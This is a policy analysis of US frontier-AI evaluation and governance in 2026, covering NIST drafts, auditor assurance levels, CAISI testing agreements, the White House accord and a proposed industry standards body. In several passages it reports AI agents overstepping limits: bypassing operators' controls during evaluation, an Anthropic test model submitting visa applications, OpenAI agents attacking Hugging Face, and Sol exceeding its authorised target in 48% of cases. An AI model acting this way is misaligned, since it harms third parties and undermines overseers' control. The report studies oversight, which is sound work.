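Most of the written guidance so far concerns method. NIST's draft on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, is for technical staff at companies that develop, buy or test AI systems. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the result. Civil rights organisations welcomed the draft in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and suggested ways to strengthen and expand it. The draft's clearest known user is the International Network, which based much of its own guidance on it. The Network's guidance leaves out tests of safeguards, most tests of AI agents (systems that use tools and act over many steps), and studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task.

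NIST has begun to fill the last of these gaps with a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, published on 24 November 2026 and open for comment until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is the help a model gives beyond what a person could already do. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI has accordingly become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

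Another NIST document, AI 800-3, deals with statistics. GPQA Diamond, one of the three tests it uses as examples, has 198 science questions. If a model answers 80% correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or 2.8 percentage points, so its true rate on questions of that kind could plausibly lie between about 74% and 86%. NIST proposes a statistical model that also estimates the difficulty of each question. In a simple version, the log-odds that model *i* answers question *j* correctly are *a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ, where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. NIST tested this approach on 22 leading models and found that it often estimated the uncertainty more precisely. Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy test, but the statistical method works just as well on newer tests.

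NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft goes furthest in standardising only the method, leaving organisations to customise their tests. This suits a hospital and a bank with different needs, but it would not help a regulator compare two frontier models unless both developers built the same evaluation.

NIST's blind testing programme gives entrants common data. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that the programme starts with image analysis in three fields, including quantum science. Participation is voluntary, and PYMNTS reports that NIST warned against overinterpreting the early results. NIST may learn from the programme how to run secure tests, but the first subjects have little to do with the most serious risks.

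A protocol also has to prevent the test itself from doing damage. In October 2026 NIST and two federal security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent bypasses its operators' controls during training or evaluation. One, according to ExecutiveGov, is to confirm that an agent is contained before letting it resume work. CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, is broader and mainly concerns how agents identify themselves, connect to other systems and stay secure.

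Three other bodies have published work on AI testing:

- MLCommons, an industry consortium, released AILuminate in December 2024. It tests chatbots with prompts in 12 categories of hazard, keeps part of the prompts secret, and gives each system one of five grades from poor to excellent. It is closer to a common protocol than anything from NIST, but it concerns everyday harms from chatbots more than the dangerous capabilities of frontier models.
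- A joint committee of ISO and IEC is writing a series on AI testing, numbered 42119. It gives general guidance for many kinds of AI system and doesn't set tasks or scores for frontier models.
- The Frontier Model Forum has published reports on how its members assess dangerous capabilities and work with outside assessors. The members know these tests best, but they are also the companies whose models the tests may hold back.

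| Work | Author | Status in December 2026 | Does it fix the test itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2, benchmark evaluations | NIST | Draft of January 2026 | No |
| AI 800-3, statistics | NIST | Published in 2026 | No |
| AI 200-2, TEVV-Athlon | NIST | Draft of August 2026 | No |
| SP 2400-801, uplift | NIST | Draft, open for comment | Title and aim concern method |
| Automated evaluation | International Network | Published in July 2026 | No |
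| DualChem | Scale AI with CAISI | In use on about 30 models | Yes, with secret questions |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | In use | Yes, partly secret |
| 42119 series | ISO/IEC | Partly in development | No |

All of this is voluntary, and none of the NIST drafts sets a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The White House has its own testing framework but has not published it.

### Joint tests by the national institutes

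The national AI institutes have also run joint tests. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes held the first exercise, testing Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented facts about a text it was given. A second exercise in 2025 tested two models in ten languages. It found that safeguards were somewhat weaker in languages other than English and that AI graders still needed human checks. A third, later that year, tested agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

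The institutes used these exercises mainly to test methods, not to rank models. That was sensible, because a laboratory can't tell whether its procedure is ambiguous until another laboratory tries to follow it. The exercises used models whose weights anyone can download, so every institute could run the same version. This is harder with the latest commercial models, because companies may change the service and some institutes may not have access. The exercises' results are therefore encouraging for cooperation, but they don't show that institutes would agree in their evaluations of a frontier model.

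### Assurance levels for auditors

A published score also gives little idea of how thorough the evaluation was. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that clear. The readiness dates in the table are forecasts from January 2026, and they call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Ready? | Rough cost |
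|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and a little internal information | Abilities that take skill to bring out, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal documents, samples of test records, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | By mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
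| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, and any process or decision they ask about | Very sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, and hardware and buildings at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. METR had access to two versions of Sol, as well as its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. This access looks most like AAL-1. Under a confidentiality agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post. It reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Labelling evaluations by level could prevent this common misunderstanding,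 because readers would not have to find the caveat in a footnote.

However, the levels depend more on the auditors' access and independence than on the quality of the test. An AAL-2 auditor who reproduces a company's evaluation on faulty questions will confirm a faulty score. More access helps with cheating and test recognition, since auditors can examine records and the model's internals, but it doesn't settle what the test should measure.

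Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, so they may benefit if the idea is adopted. Money is a more immediate obstacle. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If CAISI spent its entire annual budget on AAL-2 audits, it could pay for about ten.

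### Standardise the test, or the method and the report?

The case for common tests now is that people compare models anyway. Without an agreed set-up, developers can choose one that flatters their model, and journalists will put the results side by side. Even an imperfect common test can improve on that. ARC Prize's Standard harness understates what Astra can do, but it applies the same conditions to every company and shows clearly how far Astra improved on Sol.

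A score that is good enough for ranking models may be too sensitive to the choice of harness for a safety rule. Suppose a test of dangerous abilities behaved like ARC-AGI-3, and a law let companies release a model without extra safeguards if it scored below 80%. Astra would fall below that threshold with one harness but not with the other. A company could release it on the basis of the lower score, and criminals could then use the harness that produced the higher one.

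With 37 points at stake, companies would also have reason to fight over which harness to use. They lose less by agreeing to report the settings, the number of attempts, the treatment of cheating and the full range of results. Such a report would also have prevented confusion over Astra's 99.9% among those who read it.

But rules on reporting alone leave too much to the developer. OpenAI's launch page for Astra states that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test that OpenAI designed, against 48% for Sol without its production safeguards. The number of cases matters, because if OpenAI had run 100, a true rate of up to about 3% could still have produced no failures. Even with complete reporting, nobody could compare the result with another company's unless that company ran the same test.

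The evidence supports standardising some parts of AI evaluation now, but not all of it. Standards bodies could already settle how to report results, handle cheating and check questions for faults. They could also ask for every result under two conditions, as ARC Prize now does: one set-up that is the same for all models, and one designed to get the best performance from each. The questions should stay outside the standard, in private sets that an independent body inspects and replaces. It is too early for a law to classify models as safe or unsafe by their score on one such test.

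Other fields decide whether a protocol is ready by sending the same sample to several laboratories and comparing their results. If five AI institutes independently followed a protocol on the same frontier model and their scores fell within 3 points of each other, the protocol could reliably separate models that were 10 points apart. If their scores differed by 37 points, the protocol would still need work, even if many organisations had approved it.

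## The record so far of US testing agreements, the White House accord and the proposed industry body

The United States has no common evaluation protocol for frontier models. Officials have instead made voluntary agreements with companies about access to models, internal controls and outside auditors. Most date from 2026, and the first deadlines under the best known, the White House accord, fall on 31 December. As a result, there is far less evidence about these agreements than about cable boxes or toxic emissions, and some of it comes from anonymous officials and employees.

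| Date | Event | How firmly it is known |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Three more companies agree to let CAISI test unreleased models | Officially announced |
| 2 June | President Trump orders a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities | Public order |
| 14 July | The head of Google DeepMind proposes an industry-funded standards body | Published proposal |
| 3 August | The White House says the testing framework is finished | Announced, but without the text |
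| 24 September | Three companies are said to be planning a standards body without government oversight | Press report from anonymous sources |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Published text |
| 3 December | The signatories accept dates for their commitments | White House statement |

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI's agreements give government evaluators access to models before their public release. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the office since 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI plan. The Commerce Department said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

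This already achieves more than the White House commitments of 2023 did, because someone outside the company runs the model. But the count of 40 doesn't show how many different models CAISI tested, how thorough the tests were, or whether any company changed a model because of them. Some of the tests covered models already on the market, which CAISI could have examined without an agreement.

Tom's Hardware describes the five companies as every major American frontier developer, but the list leaves out Meta.

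CAISI also had no permanent legal basis in May. Members of Congress had drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed. The administration could therefore rename the office, as it did in June 2025, and change its leadership at will. One director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

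At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A company in that position might hesitate to show a government office more than its agreement requires. An evaluator needs some distance from the government's disputes with the companies it tests, as well as from the companies themselves, which is the more common concern.

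### The June order and the unpublished framework

In early May the press reported that the administration was considering a compulsory review of models before release. The hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials. The order Trump signed on 2 June instead called for a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. A White House official said the government had finished the framework by the deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

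Two months is very fast compared with the European standards committee or the US voting machine guidelines. However, Wang (2026) reported the next day, in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, that the White House did not disclose the document, the measurements it uses or the date when companies would start using it.

The good reasons for keeping test questions secret apply much less to the rules on how many attempts a model gets, which harness the evaluator uses or who sees the result. Publishing those rules would let other laboratories try the procedure and find its faults. While the whole text is secret, nobody outside the process can tell whether it is a precise protocol or a few pages of general advice.

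The government also showed in June that it could act against a model without an agreed framework. It imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive for the safety problems officials had found, according to a Bloomberg report that Claims Journal reprinted as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

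The framework is therefore formally voluntary, but companies are under pressure to take part. A developer that refuses a test may fear what officials will do to its next model. Each company faces this threat separately, so free-riding does little to weaken it. But the threat encourages companies to satisfy whichever officials are in charge rather than follow a written standard. Cooperation didn't reliably protect companies either, since Anthropic had renewed its agreement with CAISI only weeks before the export controls.

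### The four commitments of the accord

The White House accord is a single page. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the four layers of control that each company promised:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking into technical systems or gaining access to them in unintended ways.
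2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Suppose a company's monitoring software fails to record some of the websites its AI agents visit. The internal team should notice the gap. If it doesn't, the auditor should, and the board committee should then make sure that engineers close it. If the controls, the team and the auditor each miss a problem 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if the team and the auditor both work from the same incomplete records, they will probably miss the same problem, and the chance that all three miss it stays close to 30%. The extra layers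 help most when the auditor can collect its own evidence.

Banks and listed companies use this arrangement. Mondaq describes it as management controls followed by internal testing, independent testing and board oversight, and suggests that such rules may stay useful longer than rules on how to build a model. That is an advantage in AI, where a test can become useless within six months.

According to the same analysis, the signatories did not agree on who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, which methods to use, what an audit report must contain or whether the public will see it. No federal agency supervises the accord, and it carries no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method. The companies promised to meet regularly to establish standards, so the accord is at most a promise to write a technical standard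 later.

Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but it signed the accord, which creates no legal duties and leaves nearly all the details to the company. The theory of voluntary standards predicts this choice. Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models, was not among the six signatories. Several journalists, including Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, stress that the text is voluntary, while Trump called it "morally binding".

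### The task force and the December deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its heads include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

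At that meeting the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and essential services, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord, and Emil Michael, a defence official, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of security breaches and other incidents.

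The task force's leaders also told AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Despite the leaders' warning, new rules were not on the agenda of the meeting that followed.

Officials and the signatories met again on 3 December and set the first dates. The White House now listed SpaceX where the accord had listed xAI. The following terms come from a Reuters report carried by CNA.

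| Date | What the companies undertook |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

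The dates are a clear improvement on the copyright law of 1998, under which nobody had to call a meeting and there was never a deadline. This time officials called a meeting, and the companies accepted deadlines within about nine weeks of signing. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. If a company publicly names its auditor, anyone can check whether it met the first deadline.

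Oddly, though, the companies are to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine. An auditor hired on 31 December would have only a month to work before the board committee met. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated that even a limited audit of one system takes several weeks to a few months, so the first board reviews will probably cover plans more than findings. The wording on the board meeting is also weaker, since the companies only "aim" to hold it.

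As published, "minimum internal standards" could mean either a common minimum that all six companies share or a separate minimum that each company writes for itself. Under the second reading, one company could meet the 31 January deadline by requiring a person to approve every action its agents take outside a test environment, and another by only reviewing the records once a week.

In the Fortune article *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Desai (2026) points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. For example, an assessor might have helped design the controls under review, or might agree to a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Customers might then mistake a limited report for approval of the whole system. Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties before they start and to submit to independent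 checks of their own work.

Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements. Her objection is still sound, because the accord does not define independence. Her commercial interest matters more in judging the remedy. Accreditation could keep out incompetent auditors, but could also favour established firms over small research groups that may know more about testing models.

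### The planned Standards Authority

Some of the companies were already planning a body that could fill these gaps. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. Developers would submit their models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

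Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new body would have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA. According to Claims Journal, the plan would have given Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks worried about AI-assisted hacking, and AI companies wanted more predictable treatment than they had received in June.

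On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing anonymous sources, reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They had wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration.

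The proposed industry body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it was meant to set standards for testing before release and for reporting safety incidents, and to certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator has reported a formal launch in October, but that source is too weak to confirm it.

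Certifying auditors would fill a gap in the accord, but the signatories must hire auditors by 31 December. Unless the authority starts work quickly, the signatories will choose their first auditors without its help, and the authority may later have to decide whether to certify firms that its own founders already employ.

### How the plan differs from FINRA

FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from public law. A firm that wants to sell securities to the public generally has to join. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can review its disciplinary decisions. FINRA inspects its members and can fine them or expel them from the business.

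| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | The SEC | The federal government | None |
| Main source of money | Industry | Mostly industry | Not disclosed |
| Must companies take part? | Yes, for most firms that deal with the public | Not at first, but later as a condition of release | No legal requirement reported |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion from the business | Eventually, keeping a model off the US market | Not disclosed |

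The difference in sanctions could decide whether the body works. Suppose a new model will earn $10 million a day and a test finds a fault that takes thirty days to fix. Waiting costs the developer up to $300 million. If leaving the body would cost only $100 million in lost trust, the developer does better by leaving and releasing the model. A broker can't do the same, because leaving FINRA means losing the right to deal with the public. A body without legal powers can enforce a standard only as long as following it costs less than leaving.

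Reputation may be worth more than that to a company whose customers include banks and governments. Insurers or federal buyers could also require certification, as federal buyers once did for secure software, but nobody has announced such a requirement.

Supervision would help with antitrust law too. If three leading competitors decide together which tests a model must pass, and perhaps how long a release must wait, their agreement could draw a lawsuit. The law of 2004 lowers that risk only for standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, and it does not excuse every agreement that harms competition. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them, and it came last in SaferAI's review of safety frameworks, so it might find a demanding standard especially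 costly to meet. Still, any court or smaller rival would also ask who writes the rules.

Having a small founding group may help the Standards Authority do well on the first of the four tests. Political scientists and economists who study standards expect like-minded firms to finish a standard sooner than large, divided committees, and the three companies all publicly support outside testing. But companies that join later, or that release their models' weights for anyone to download, might find that the founders wrote the standard around their own products.

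The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a way to limit this influence. Its authors include NIST's former chief AI adviser and the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer. They would separate the jobs of writing the specifications, building the testing equipment, and evaluating the models. Only neutral sources would fund the specifications, while AI companies could pay for shared equipment through a body such as MLCommons. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

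Neutral funding is a good idea, but it would not completely remove the companies' influence. The same article notes that people able to test frontier models increasingly work for private companies, and a committee with neutral funding would still need their knowledge. FINRA's safeguard is a board on which public members outnumber industry members, but the article warns that even those public members can drift towards industry's priorities.

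The article also notes that, unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for foreign spies and might produce findings that need to be classified. A private authority has no power to classify information and might not be allowed to receive secret government assessments. This is a practical reason to involve the government, even if the companies are sincere.

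### What could make the promises enforceable

The accord has no enforcement procedure, but the FTC can still act against a company that deceives consumers by breaking a public promise. If a developer announced that it had hired an independent auditor when it had not, the FTC could bring a fairly simple case. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". The December dates therefore make the promises easier to enforce, at least where a company makes a specific public statement about meeting them.

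When the FTC first brings a case against a company, it usually obtains an order telling the company to stop, and it can seek fines if the company violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. An AI company might likewise face a large fine only for its second broken promise.

The administration has also told the FTC to be careful with AI. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a review of investigations begun under the previous administration, and for changes to past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC set aside one such order, against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed agencies that would deal with misuse of AI after the accord, he named the Justice Department,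 the FBI and the CIA but left out the FTC. However, the FTC's chairman helps to lead the task force. He may therefore know more about broken promises than most enforcers would, but any case he brought would be against companies whose cooperation his task force needs.

State laws provide a firmer basis for enforcement. California can already fine large developers that violate their own published safety frameworks. If a company copies its accord commitments into its framework, they become enforceable in California, which also gives the company a reason to leave them out. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, one day after the accord's first deadline. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

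Two California bills, as their sponsors proposed them in 2025, went further towards regulating the auditors. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained an affirmative defence in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The accord can't give companies that legal benefit. But if several certifiers compete for customers, developers may choose the most lenient one that courts will still accept, a risk economists have described for standards bodies in general.

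Private lawsuits may matter sooner than either. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over its agents' July attack, during testing, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs rely on a California law against computer intrusion and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic has warned investors in the prospectus for its planned share offering that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

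The accord could become evidence in cases like these. Its signatories wrote that the controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", according to the text reprinted by The Western Journal. A company that skipped the audit and then caused harm would struggle to convince a jury that a careful developer didn't need one. Hurwitz and Lu's survey of past cases suggests that a court would treat such evidence as relevant but not conclusive.

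Congress has passed no law to fall back on if the accord fails. After the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Trump opposes federal legislation. The legislation hinted at in the accord therefore remains a weak threat, although a serious incident could change that quickly, as the Colonial Pipeline attack did for pipeline security.

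### Supporters and critics

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start" and said the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of review. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that innovation and safety do not conflict. Both companies signed the accord. Nvidia also sells the chips that the other signatories use for training, so any rule that slowed training could reduce its sales.

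Supporters without products to sell have been more guarded. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The better argument for a voluntary start, which the measurement studies support, is that nobody yet knows which tests should be required by law, and six companies trying different audits for a year could produce useful evidence. But the companies would have to publish enough about those audits for others to compare them, and they have not promised to publish anything.

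Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the approach. He told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the public bears the harm from unsafe decisions. Facial recognition and Do Not Track were so difficult for the same reason. The problem is smaller for some of the accord's subjects, since a developer whose agents break into another company's systems can expect lawsuits and lost customers. Rare disasters make it worse because they could do more harm than the company could pay for.

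Stan reports that Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, have also criticised self-regulation. Their criticism is convincing when the alternative is a competent regulator with good tests. In June, however, US officials suddenly imposed controls on particular models without publishing any criteria. A written voluntary standard might restrain officials as well as companies.

### The four tests in December 2026

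| Arrangement | Written? | Adopted? | Followed? | Effective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Yes, but with no common published protocol | By five developers | Partly visible: more than 40 evaluations | Unknown |
| Cyber-testing framework | Finished, according to an official, but unpublished | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| White House accord | A page of commitments, no technical standard | By six companies | First deadline is 31 December | Too early to say |
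| Standards Authority | Nothing published | Three companies are planning it | Does not arise | Does not arise |

Of the three, the CAISI agreements have the best record, mainly because there is a count of the evaluations government staff have completed. A fuller account would state, for each evaluation, when CAISI received the model, how long it had to test it, which abilities it tested and whether the developer changed anything afterwards. CAISI could publish most of this without revealing dangerous details.

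In January, the easiest part of the accord to check will be whether six companies hired auditors. Hiring them would show that the companies had kept one promise on time, but not that the auditors were independent or had enough access. The evidence from Responsible Care is a reason not to assume that a company that keeps its visible promises is also keeping the others.

The one hint that outside scrutiny can change a model before release comes from OpenAI's changes to Sol. OpenAI made them after a government request that it considered excessive, and the public accounts do not describe the fault that officials found or show that the changes fixed it.
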